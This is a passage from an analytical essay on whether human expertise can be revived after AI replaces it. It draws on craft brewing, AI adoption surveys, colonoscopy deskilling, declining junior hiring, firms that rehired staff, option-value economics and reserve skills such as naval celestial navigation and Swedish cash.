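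Resource partitioning theory predicts that as a market becomes more concentrated, more specialist firms will open and fewer will fail. Carroll and Swaminathan tested it on the openings and closures of American breweries and found strong support. Swaminathan (2001), in *Resource Partitioning and the Evolution of Specialist Organizations*, found similar support among American wineries between 1941 and 1990.

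Taste does not fully explain the niche, because many drinkers wanted a beer from a small independent producer. According to George, the large brewers introduced specialty beers, some of them as good as the small brewers' and more consistent, but could not stop the growth of the small firms. AcaWiki's *Why the microbrewery movement?* explains that Carroll and Swaminathan treated contract brewers, who sell craft-style beer made with rented equipment, as a less authentic type of specialist. *Organizational processes of resource partitioning* (Carroll, Dobrev and Swaminathan, 2002) lists four mechanisms that can create niches: location, customization, cultural feeling against mass production, and the use of purchases to display status.

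In the selection equation used earlier, human-run firms had the same growth disadvantage with every customer. If they have an advantage with customers at the edge of the market, their share of the whole market settles at about the share those customers make up, rather than falling towards zero. The trade survives as long as those customers can support at least one firm.

But AI may leave human specialists a smaller niche than mass production left small brewers. A large brewery gives up some economies of scale when it makes a special beer, whereas an AI system might write an unusual insurance policy for almost the same cost as a standard one. Human underwriters could then no longer rely on selling customized policies. They would be safer where AI performs badly, for instance in insuring rare types of ship with few past losses for it to learn from.

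Cultural feeling against machines is also less dependable than the American example suggests. George reports that the researchers found that people in Hong Kong did not romanticize traditional brewing, and remembered home-brewed beer for its uneven quality and doubtful hygiene. If human underwriters were known for bias or careless errors, shipowners might remember them just as unfavorably.

The revival of small brewing in America began with a surviving brewery. According to Choices (2017), an agricultural economics magazine, economists date the movement to 1965, when Fritz Maytag bought the Anchor Brewing Company of San Francisco. Small brewers have kept their niche but have not regained most of the market. Their share of American beer in 2025 was 13.3 percent by volume, according to Just Drinks' *Craft outpaces US beer market*, and about a quarter by value, according to Beervana's *The Final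 Numbers for Craft Beer in 2025 Are … Not Great*. Two large companies sold about two thirds of the country's beer in 2019, according to *Has Anheuser-Busch Let the Steam Out of Craft Beer?*.

A niche can still disappear in a downturn if it has few firms. Axios' *Craft beer's decline sets new records in 2025* (2026) reports that 481 craft breweries closed in 2025. Such losses do not threaten the craft while 9,578 breweries remain, but a niche with three human-run insurers could disappear in one recession.

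### The four cases compared

| Case | Cause of loss | What survived | Time to return | Cost | Former role or niche |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American rare-earth magnets | Cheaper, subsidised production in China | Factories abroad, American laboratories | About 20 years to MP Materials' first finished magnets, with a large factory due from 2028 | More than $1.25 billion for one factory, plus public loans and guarantees | Aiming for a large domestic industry, not yet achieved |
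| Polaroid film | Digital cameras | Machines and some staff | 21 months to a poor first product | Private investment in one factory | Niche |
| Swiss mechanical watches | Cheap, accurate quartz watches | Some makers, brands and craftsmen | About 25 years | The industry's own investment, helped by sales of quartz watches | Niche by number, leader by value |
| Small American breweries | Lower costs at large breweries | A few small breweries | About 35 years from Maytag's purchase to 1,400 breweries | Spread across many founders | Niche, with 13.3 percent of volume |

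Film, watches and craft beer came back because enough buyers were willing to pay more for the old product or the old way of making it. Most magnet buyers care only about performance, price and supply, and the government has had to pay for much of that industry's return. Ship insurance seems closer to magnets. If human underwriting disappeared, it would probably return on a large scale only if a state paid for it, or if AI-run insurers made such costly mistakes that people became the cheaper option.

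None of the four cases tests what happens when competition closes the last working example of a trade and people want it back decades later. Magnet making continued in foreign factories, and some Swiss watchmakers and American brewers survived at home. Only production of integral film for Polaroid cameras stopped completely, and Polaroid itself ended it.

The sample also favours success, as the government cases did. Raffaelli chose Swiss watches because they had come back, and the other examples in his working paper, such as fountain pens, streetcars and vinyl records, had come back too. Suppose competition closes 100 trades, people later want 20 of them back, and someone seriously tries to revive eight. If four of those attempts succeed, a historian who studies the attempts will find a success rate of one half, even though only a fifth of the trades people wanted back have returned. The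 80 trades that nobody missed don't show whether revival is possible, since a trade can stay lost simply because nobody has a use for it.

When Polaroid closed its film factory in Enschede, it also closed a less famous one in Mexico that made a different type of instant film. The Impossible Project did not restart the Mexican factory, which its 2009 statement mentions in half a sentence.

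## What firms using AI have lost so far, and what they have reversed

Delegation to AI can increase in an industry because existing firms adopt it, because customers move to firms that already use it, or because AI-run firms open while human-run firms close. Economists can measure these contributions separately with a decomposition, a method they use mainly to study productivity. It requires every firm's market share and the share of its decisions that it delegates, both at the start and at the end of a period.

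Suppose that three ship insurers, North, South and East, are in business at the start. East then closes and a newcomer, West, opens.

| Insurer | Market share at the start | Market share at the end | Policies AI prices at the start | Policies AI prices at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 50 percent | 40 percent | none | 40 percent |
| South | 20 percent | 40 percent | all | all |
| East | 30 percent | closed | none | closed |
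| West | not yet open | 20 percent | not yet open | all |

AI priced 20 percent of the industry's policies at the start and 76 percent at the end, a rise of 56 points. Let *w* be a firm's market share, *d* the share of its policies that AI prices, and *D* the same share for the whole industry, with 0 marking the start and 1 the end. The rise is then

*D*₁ − *D*₀ = Σ *w*₀(*d*₁ − *d*₀) + Σ (*w*₁ − *w*₀)(*d*₁ − *D*₀) + Σ *w*₁(*d*₁ − *D*₀) + Σ *w*₀(*D*₀ − *d*₀)

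The four sums measure, in order, adoption inside surviving firms, shifts in market share between those firms, entry, and exit. Adoption contributes 20 points because North held half the market and began delegating 40 percent of its policies. Shifts in market share contribute 14 points because South's growth adds 16 and North's decline subtracts 2. West's entry adds 16 points and East's closure adds 6. The last three sums make up selection, which accounts for 36 of the 56 points.

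East's closure adds little to this sum, even though East was the last insurer where people priced every policy. A small contribution from closures could therefore hide the loss that matters most for a return to human underwriting. The calculation also leaves out firms' motives, and North may have adopted AI only because South was taking its customers. A takeover of East would count as a closure even if its underwriters kept their jobs.

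### What the adoption figures measure

Nobody seems to have published such a decomposition for delegation to AI, and the official American statistics lack the necessary figures because they record only whether a business uses AI at all. The US Census Bureau found that 22 percent of American businesses used AI at the end of July 2026, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The rate had reached 24.6 percent by early October, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied.

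The bureau asks whether a business has used AI in any of its functions in the past two weeks. An insurer whose marketing staff draft an advertisement with a chatbot counts the same as one whose AI prices every policy. Tran notes that about half of the businesses using AI appeared not to use it for any of the tasks listed in a February survey by the bureau, and most of the rest said AI supplemented their employees.

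In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Census Bureau economists Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 66 percent of businesses using AI used it only to help people with their tasks. Among those that had replaced any tasks with AI, 71 percent had replaced only a small number. Only about 10 percent of the businesses the bureau contacted answered, so these percentages are less certain than a sample of 117,000 businesses might suggest.

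Other surveys have found much higher rates of AI use. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. Goldman Sachs found that 86 percent of small businesses that had been through its training programme used AI, though The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that only 15 percent had fully integrated it into their core operations. Part of the difference comes from firm size. Large firms use AI more, but the Census Bureau's main figure counts a firm with three employees the same as one with 30,000. The working paper version of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the rate rose from 18 to 32 percent when the bureau's economists weighted firms by number of employees.

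Until November 2025, when it broadened the question, the U.S. Census Bureau asked firms only about AI used in producing goods or services. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that about 12 percent of firms with 250 or more employees said yes to the narrower question in September 2025, and about 30 percent said yes to the broader one by February 2026. Joining the two series would make a change of wording look like a surge in adoption. In October 2026 the bureau changed the question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order.

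The readings between those two changes are comparable, and they suggest that selection isn't yet the main reason more businesses use AI. The national rate rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent eleven months later. Suppose that a tenth of businesses close in a year and as many open, which is roughly normal in the United States, and that 30 percent of the new businesses use AI, compared with 10 percent of those that close. This turnover would raise the rate by only 2 points a year, so most of the 7-point rise would have come from existing businesses that started using AI.

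### Growth and closure among users and non-users

Firms that use AI more seem to be growing faster. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that revenue grew in 2025 at 68 percent of small businesses that used AI frequently and 37 percent of those that used it rarely or never. Revenue fell at 9 percent of the frequent users and 21 percent of the others. Texas Border Business's *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* reports a similar finding from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for business. Small businesses using AI were more likely, by at least 7 percentage points, to report growing sales, profits and workforces.

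Early selection would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency for successful firms to try new tools. Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use at younger and more productive firms, yet nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. If the executives are right, AI cannot explain much of the difference in growth, and firms that were already doing well were more likely to adopt it.

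The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the following three years. In the ship insurance example, AI cut the cost of handling a policy from $100 to $60, which drove human-run firms out of business. A 1.4 percent saving would be only about $1.40 per policy, and a human-run insurer earning $20 per policy could survive that disadvantage. However, some industries could save much more than the average, and the executives may be underestimating AI, since the tools have improved quickly.

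None of these surveys measures closures, because closed firms do not answer questionnaires. The Census Bureau surveys each business every twelve weeks for a year. It could probably match the answers to its records of business closures, but it does not seem to have published closure rates for users and non-users of AI. So there is no direct evidence for or against the claim that competition is already eliminating firms that refuse AI.

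There are also signs of demand for human work. In the PYMNTS survey, 23 percent of small businesses said they had gained customers who wanted a person to do the work, and 14 percent were being paid to fix AI output. Demand for these repairs grows as more firms delegate to AI, and the work keeps the skills of the people who do it in practice.

### Colonoscopies without AI

Firms can lose skill to AI long before any go out of business. The best-known workplace evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor works.

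*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, comparing the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after. The study covered 1,443 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent after.

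That is a fall of 6 points, or about 60 fewer patients per thousand with a detected adenoma. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.6 to 10.5 points, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education publisher, so the true fall could be much smaller or larger. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Because the study compared two periods, anything else that changed between them could have contributed to the result. For example, the centres performed many more colonoscopies in total after the software arrived, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. Comparing these centres with others that never introduced AI would have helped rule out such causes.

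Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Rogelberg (2025) reports Romańczyk's suggestion that over-reliance on the software was partly responsible. Doctors who expect a machine to highlight adenomas may search the screen less carefully, and they might resume careful searching within days of losing the machine. A decayed skill would take longer to return. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by withdrawing the software for several months and measuring detection repeatedly, but this study did not do so.

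Later evidence points away from deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in an endoscopy journal, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal about AI-assisted colonoscopy. Doctors could plausibly learn from the software as well as rely on it. Similarly, how much the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's trial learned depended on how they used their assistant.

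Doctors at the Polish centres still performed every colonoscopy, with or without AI. The centres had delegated only part of one task, and the rest of the human-run alternative was intact. The result is evidence that unaided performance can fall within months, but it does not show how a hospital would recover after a generation without trained doctors.

### Fewer openings for beginners

A shortage of successors may be a more serious problem than declining skill among people already in their jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of each occupation's tasks a language model could help with or take over.

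They found no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the three less exposed groups, it grew by about 10 percent. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed groups. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall.

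Employers produced this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before. Similarly, the small businesses in the PYMNTS survey were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay someone off. Catalini and colleagues' model of missing juniors would predict this pattern, which is easy to overlook because nobody has to be dismissed.

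The decline in junior hiring seems to be happening largely inside surviving firms, as choice-driven delegation would imply. Selection among firms can't explain much of the gap, because the main sample includes only firms that were present throughout and so excludes any that closed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they added firms that entered or left the data.

New firms may later add to the loss of junior posts. ADP's clients in the sample are mostly larger businesses, and few have under ten employees, so the sample could miss much of what happens at start-ups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early evidence that companies built around AI from the start employ fewer, more senior people. Such a company resembles the AI-run newcomers in the insurance example because it has never had junior posts to reopen.

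Whether AI caused the gap is still in dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates because they began to rise a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation. They found that employment of young workers fell by 17.9 points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. After they accounted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the figure was 17.8, so interest rates seem to explain very little of the gap. Leaving out technology companies also made little difference.

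Remote work is another possible explanation, because employers may be reluctant to hire beginners whom nobody can supervise in person. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work explained much of the apparent effect of AI. In the payroll data, however, adjusting for remote work reduced the difference only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the results may disagree because the datasets differ.

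Accounting for education weakens the result most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the difference halved to 9 points. In another version of the sample, it fell from 19 points to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. The data are consistent with two explanations. Graduates may have faced some other problem, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or AI may have affected occupations with more graduates more strongly because it is good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach.

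Employment in exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic, so some decline afterwards was likely. The relative position of young workers in those occupations fell by about 30 points from its peak in mid-2020. About 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and the other 17 took their position below its 2018–2019 level. A return to normal would have ended by late 2022, but the decline continued for more than three years.

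The effect may not be as large across the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but only 2.2 points in a large government survey, and the government estimate is compatible with no gap. However, SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar declines in hiring in the United States and Britain.

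If the whole 19 percent shortfall were real and lasted, it would shrink a trade without ending it. The twenty insurers in the first example employed 600 underwriters and needed twenty recruits a year to replace retirees. With about sixteen recruits a year, they would still have nearly 490 underwriters after thirty years. The danger is that the shortfall keeps growing, as it has been, or that hiring in some trades falls much further than the average.

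### Companies that took work back

Some firms have already reversed decisions to replace people with AI. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. A union challenged the cuts, arguing that call volumes were rising, and in August the bank apologised and told the affected staff they could keep their jobs. The reversal was easy because the bank had hardly begun to lose the people it needed.

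Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, took longer. It launched an AI customer service chatbot in early 2024 and promoted it as doing the work of hundreds of people. In 2025 it began recruiting human representatives again, and its chief executive admitted that the company had gone too far in using the chatbot to cut costs, according to the Associated Press's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back*. Klarna could do this without its former staff because many other companies still employed people in customer service, and a newcomer can learn the job fairly quickly.

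Klarna's return to human staff was also partial. According to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire Staff Quickly*, the chatbot still answers routine enquiries and people handle the complicated ones. That may be a sensible division of labour, but beginners would normally learn on the routine enquiries.

Ford's case involves skills that take much longer to acquire. In June 2026 the carmaker said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after automated quality checks disappointed it. *AI Fails To Rise To The Occasion* (Hill, 2026) gives the number as 300. Ford had brought the engineers in over three years, and they included former employees and people from its suppliers. Charles Poon, a Ford vice-president, said the company had not preserved what its experienced engineers knew before many of them left (Outlook Business, *Ford Calls Back Its 'Gray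 Beards' After Betting Too Much on AI*).

Ford has not said it dismissed all 350 because of AI, as IBTimes UK notes, although many headlines described this as Ford rehiring workers whom AI had replaced. The case is still useful evidence about recovery. Ford could find veterans because its suppliers had kept employing engineers and some of its former staff were willing to return. Finding them would have been harder if every carmaker and supplier had delegated the same work twenty years earlier.

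The veterans now lead compulsory quality reviews and mentor younger employees. In the same month, Ford took first place in the J.D. Power quality ranking for the first time in sixteen years (Stan, 2026, *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong*). Ford credits both the engineers and AI, and it has added more than 100,000 AI-powered software tests, so the ranking doesn't show that the engineers caused the improvement. The veterans also help retrain the AI systems, so rehiring them may eventually allow Ford to delegate more to AI.

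It is hard to tell how common these reversals are. The staffing firm Robert Half surveyed 2,000 American hiring managers, and 32 percent said their organizations had eliminated a role or let someone go because of AI or automation and later rehired for the same role. They most often said they rehired because AI could not replace institutional knowledge or context. But Census Bureau economists found only 2 percent of firms had cut jobs because of AI, and in August 2026 the New York Fed found only 4 percent of service firms in its region had laid workers off because of it. Robert Half's managers may work for much larger firms than average, or may have counted changes that other surveys would not attribute to AI. The survey is therefore poor evidence that a third of firms have reversed such cuts.

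Returning to human workers can also cost a firm more than it paid before. Edison reports in *The AI Layoff Experiment Is Backfiring* that 19 percent of American workers whom AI had replaced were asked to come back, and that most wanted higher pay and job guarantees. Those demands raise *r*, the cost of restarting human work in the earlier example, so AI has to perform worse before a firm will switch back.

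Successful reversals are probably overrepresented among public examples, since a firm that looked for its old staff and could not find them has little reason to announce it. Firms that do reverse their cuts may also keep quiet. Lucy Beaumont, an executive at the employment-testing company SHL, told the Associated Press that companies don't always publicise their reversals, and suggested that their shareholders may have liked the original cuts.

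Some companies delegate work to AI and still recruit beginners. *The Work AI Handed Back*, a commentator's newsletter (Illingworth, 2026), reports that an AI agent answers 94 percent of questions to IBM's human resources department and that the company is tripling its graduate hiring. If those graduates get enough practice, IBM will have more people who could take work back from AI later, but the number of graduates alone doesn't show how much of their work AI does for them.

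### Code written by AI

AI companies have delegated a larger share of their programming to AI than most firms have of any task. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its AI system, Claude, had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic sells Claude to programmers, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a high figure.

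The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much practice engineers have lost. Suppose a team used to write 100 pages of code a week by hand, and AI now writes 80 percent of its code. If the team now merges 500 pages a week, its engineers still write 100 of them. If it still merges 100 pages, they write only 20 and have lost four fifths of their practice.

Writing code is also only part of programming. People at Anthropic may still decide what to build, review the code, and reject what they don't like. If so, they have delegated the typing and some of the problem-solving, but kept more of the judgement than the figure suggests. How much they keep depends on how carefully they review, which a count of merged code does not measure.

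The company could probably return to human programming today. Its engineers wrote nearly all of its code less than two years ago, it can still hire programmers from elsewhere, and the tools for writing code by hand still exist. This would count as a slow return under the grades of irreversibility set out earlier, and perhaps a painful one, because the staff would have to maintain much more code than they had ever written themselves.

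The prospects are less clear for people starting their careers now. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who had used AI did worst on debugging, the skill they would need most to take over code they had not written. A company whose senior engineers learned without AI could look able to resume the work until those engineers left.

No AI company appears to have published a test of whether its staff could resume the work AI now does. A company could randomly assign some teams to work without AI for a month and compare their speed and errors with those of other teams. Repeating the test every year, with recent recruits and senior engineers in separate teams, would show whether staff were losing the ability to work without AI. Each test would slow the chosen teams for a month, which is a lot to ask of a company racing its competitors.

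## The cost of keeping a human-run alternative

A ship insurer that keeps a few human underwriters alongside its AI system pays $40 more for each policy they handle. In a calm year that looks like waste, but keeping them would make it cheaper to return to human underwriting later, and economists have a way to value that benefit.

### What a remnant is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Building is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how much people will later value the land. Waiting lets people learn more before they choose. The value of keeping that choice open is called quasi-option value, and Henry published the same idea in the same year. The OECD gives three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

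Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the insurance industry will want human underwriters back, in which case their return would be worth $100 million. Expanding a surviving team would cost $20 million, and rebuilding from nothing would cost $80 million. Bringing underwriters back would be worthwhile either way, but having a team would save the industry $60 million. The expected saving is 20 percent of that, or $12 million, so the industry should keep the team if the upkeep costs less.

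The team is worth $12 million only if the planner can learn more before deciding. Suppose that in the other 80 percent of cases a return would lose $30 million, on top of the $20 million for expanding the team. A planner who had to commit today would expect a return to lose $24 million, so would rule it out and have no use for the team. If the planner could learn first but rebuilding were impossible, as in Arrow and Fisher's case, the team would be worth the full $16 million.

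Keeping the team saves the full $60 million in rebuilding costs only if the industry would otherwise rebuild from nothing. If a return were worth $50 million, nobody would spend $80 million on it. With the team in place, a return would cost $20 million and yield a net gain of $30 million. The team would then be worth 20 percent of that gain, or $6 million.

Keeping a human team costs money every year, so the relevant probability is the chance of needing the team in a given year. If there is a 2 percent chance each year that human underwriters will be needed, and having them would then save $60 million, keeping the team is worth up to $1.2 million a year.

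Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that the original result assumes information arrives whether or not anyone builds. Delegation to AI fits this assumption badly, because insurers learn how an AI system handles rare disasters partly by using it. This is a reason to delegate some of the work early, but a much weaker reason to delegate all of it, because underwriters who keep working also produce useful information when their quotes are compared with the AI system's. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value change when partial development is possible. For insurers, partial delegation may well be the best choice.

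### Why firms return late

Quasi-option value indicates what society should pay to keep an alternative, but it doesn't predict when firms would return to it. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm that can enter or leave a market whose price moves unpredictably. To enter, the firm pays a sunk cost, which it cannot recover if it leaves.

Suppose human underwriting costs $100 a policy, and restarting it costs $200 per policy of annual capacity. At 5 percent interest, the $200 adds $10 to the cost of each policy. If prices never changed, a firm would enter at any price above $110 and leave at any price below $100. If the price instead varies by about 10 percent a year and firms can leave for free, Dixit's equations imply that a firm enters only when the price reaches about $137 and leaves only when it falls to about $81.

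The gap is so wide because waiting is valuable. A firm that enters at $112 may see the price fall the next year and lose its $200. A firm already in the market puts up with losses for a while, because leaving would mean paying the $200 again if the price recovered.

In the insurance example, competition from AI pushed the price from $120 down to $80, just low enough to make human-run firms close. If a tax on AI brought the price back to $120, no human-run firm would open, even though twenty of them had once stayed in business at that price. Dixit found that this effect, a form of hysteresis, is significant even when sunk costs are small.

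*Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* shows that the gap tends to widen as sunk costs rise. If restarting cost $600 instead of $200, firms in the example would wait for a price of about $171. A surviving team that lowers the restart cost therefore makes a return both sooner and cheaper. Dixit's model assumes that a firm can always re-enter at a known cost. Once no human-run alternative survives, a founder might not know what it would cost to re-create one or whether it would work.

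### Who pays for a shared reserve

Suppose the surviving team costs $5 million to keep and is worth $12 million to the twenty insurers together, or $600,000 to each. An insurer that paid for the whole team itself would spend $5 million to gain $600,000, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. An insurer that paid anyway would have higher costs than its rivals, and under the selection equation its market share would shrink.

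A company could profit from keeping a human-run alternative. After a series of disasters, for example, the only insurer that still had human underwriters could charge high prices for their work. But rivals could hire those underwriters away, and investors might have to wait decades for a return.

A rule that applied to everyone would solve much of the problem. If a regulator charged $1 on every policy to pay for a shared team, the price would rise from $80 to $81, and no insurer under the rule could undercut another by skipping the charge. Foreign insurers outside the scheme could still charge $1 less, which matters in an international trade like shipping. Sometimes customers pay for a reserve without intending to, as buyers of mechanical watches did. Otherwise somebody has to impose the cost, and three existing reserves show different ways to do so.

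### Celestial navigation in the US Navy

Celestial navigation means finding a ship's position by measuring the angles of the sun and stars with a sextant. The US Navy stopped teaching it in stages between the late 1990s and 2006, though accounts differ on the dates. Satellite positioning was more accurate, and sailors needed time to learn the new electronic charts. As the Navy's head of training told Michigan Public (2016), "we don't have infinite training time available".

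The Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015, after the Navy had begun to worry about cyberattacks and satellite failures. Midshipmen received three hours of instruction within an existing course (Arneson, 2015, *Charting a New Course*). HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* reports that they were unlikely to plot courses by the stars straight away.

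The Navy could copy the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped requiring celestial navigation. gCaptain's *CELNAV US Merchant Marine Cadets Help Navy Knock Rust Off Sextants*, by an officer of the destroyer USS Benfold, describes a challenge for four of the academy's midshipmen to navigate with the ship's crew from Japan to Guam without GPS.

The best-known test took place in February 2022, when the amphibious assault ship USS Essex sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to California. The navigators used paper charts and did their calculations by hand. *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025) reports that the ship went five miles off course on the first day and then stayed within two miles of its planned track. A separate team tracked the ship by GPS, with orders to intervene if it strayed ten miles (U.S. Navy, *Stars Guide Essex Home*).

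The voyage shows that a prepared crew can navigate without GPS. The navigator had proposed the test and had made her crew practise on two earlier ocean crossings. She also had help from an instructor in the subject, and they each spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge. An ordinary ship that lost GPS without warning would have none of these advantages.

Ordinary ships practise much less. Since 2015 a Navy manual has required every ship to complete a day's work in celestial navigation daily. O'Donnell asked more than 1,000 students on the navigators' course whether they had ever done one, and fewer than half said they had. Most admitted it was the first duty they dropped when paperwork piled up. Taxpayers fund the training, but navigators have to find time in their day to practise, and practice competes with tasks that their superiors check.

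The Navy has since strengthened this backup. The Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* (2026) reports that the navigators' course grew from five weeks to seven, and that ships must now practise celestial navigation when crossing open ocean. It gives no figures on how many ships comply.

### Hand flying in airliners

The autopilot flies most of an airline journey, but the pilots who use it are also its backup, so they must be able to take over. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions were suitable, because it had found a rise in manual handling errors. Since 2019 it has required airline pilots to train in flying by hand at low speed and when the speed readings are unreliable. Airlines pay for this training, and because the requirement covers all American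 airlines, none can undercut the others by skipping it.

Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

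This result is discouraging for underwriters, because nearly all of their work is thinking. It also suggests practice should include the whole task. An underwriter who occasionally filled in a price on a case the AI had already analysed would exercise only the easiest part of the skill.

### Cash in Sweden

Swedes pay mostly by card and phone, but the government wants cash to work if those systems fail. Shops had been free to refuse cash, and competition was eliminating it as a fallback. Cash resembles human underwriting only in this respect, because it is an older way of paying and involves no delegated judgement.

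Since 1 July 2026, Swedish food shops and pharmacies with staffed tills have had to accept cash. The Swedish Government limited the duty to payments of up to just under 6,000 kronor and at most 25 coins. The law, *Lag om skyldighet för livsmedelsbutiker och apotek att ta emot kontant betalning* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), exempts a shop if handling cash would cost so much that it could not stay open. The exemption therefore applies to the shops under the greatest competitive pressure. The law also seems not to cover any shop that replaces all its cashiers with self-service tills.

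Sweden's Green Party, Miljöpartiet, complained that nobody checks compliance with the duty or punishes a breach. It cited the Council on Legislation, which reviews draft laws and had concluded that this one would be ineffective.

Several groups share the cost of keeping cash in use in Sweden. Shops pay to handle it, and the large banks have to provide places to withdraw and deposit it. The Riksbank, the country's central bank, issues the notes and has opened two new offices to distribute them. Its *New recommendations for public payment preparedness* advise households to hold a small part of the reserve themselves by keeping 1,000 kronor at home for each adult.

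In 2025, Bankomat, a company owned by the banks, began filling its own cash machines. Loomis had done this before, and for several years had been the only firm transporting cash in Sweden. Between May and September, up to 30 percent of Bankomat's machines were out of service at times, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026). Some counties had only one or a few working cash machines.

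Yet the banks still met their legal target, which requires 99.7 percent of people to live within 25 kilometres of a place to withdraw cash. They could count ICA supermarkets, which made up about 41 percent of withdrawal points at the end of the year. Only customers of two banks can withdraw money there, and only if staff think there is enough in the till. The telecom regulator calculated that the banks could also remove 838 cash machines from the three largest cities without breaking the rules.

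A similar rule for insurers might require each firm to employ five qualified underwriters. A firm could comply by giving the title to five people who approve whatever the AI proposes. A better rule would require regular results, such as a set number of real policies that people price before seeing the AI's quote.

### A bank's protocol for deciding what to automate

A firm could also account for the value of human work in its own decisions. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, who work at a research laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander, propose a protocol for doing this in *When Not to Automate* (2026). The protocol is not the bank's official policy.

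The protocol puts each role through five tests. The first is whether automation would bring a net benefit of at least 15 percent. The other four score risks from 0 to 1: the loss of tacit knowledge, weaker resilience when systems fail, exposure to future regulation, and damage to trust. The firm keeps the human role if either of the first two risks scores 0.70 or more. If the regulatory score is high, AI does the work under human supervision, and if the trust score is high, AI assists while a person decides. A role that passes all five tests still gets human supervision if the weighted average of its four risk scores is 0.60 or more.

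The score for tacit knowledge is

0.4(1 − *κ*) + 0.3*I* + 0.3*C*

where *κ* measures how far the firm can write the work down, *I* how hard the knowledge would be to replace, and *C* how much damage errors would do. In the paper's examples, data entry for invoices scores 0 and the firm automates it. Senior staff who approve major software designs score 0.80 and keep their jobs, although automating either role would bring the same 50 percent benefit.

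The laboratory's staff chose the weights by consensus in early 2026, drawing on earlier research but without fitting them to data. They set the 0.60 limit to give sensible answers in the paper's own stylised examples, so those examples are not evidence that the limit is right. A study comparing the protocol with past automation decisions is under way but has no results yet, and nobody has measured whether two analysts would give the same role the same scores. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge most of this and warn that a firm could adjust the settings to justify cuts it already wanted.

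Another weakness of the protocol as protection against extinction is that none of its 40 inputs records whether anyone outside the firm can still do the work. Suppose an underwriting role requires ten years' experience, two years' training and the highest level of judgement. Thirty percent of its cases are exceptions, its documentation is average, errors have a high impact and two other tasks depend on it. If only a few people in the firm hold the knowledge, the formula gives 0.71 and the firm keeps them. If all thirty underwriters share it, the score is 0.68 and the role passes that test. All twenty insurers could pass in the same year because their underwriters share the knowledge, even though each insurer is about to replace those underwriters.

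Even a well-calibrated protocol would leave a bank that followed it with higher costs than rivals that did not.

### The case against reserves

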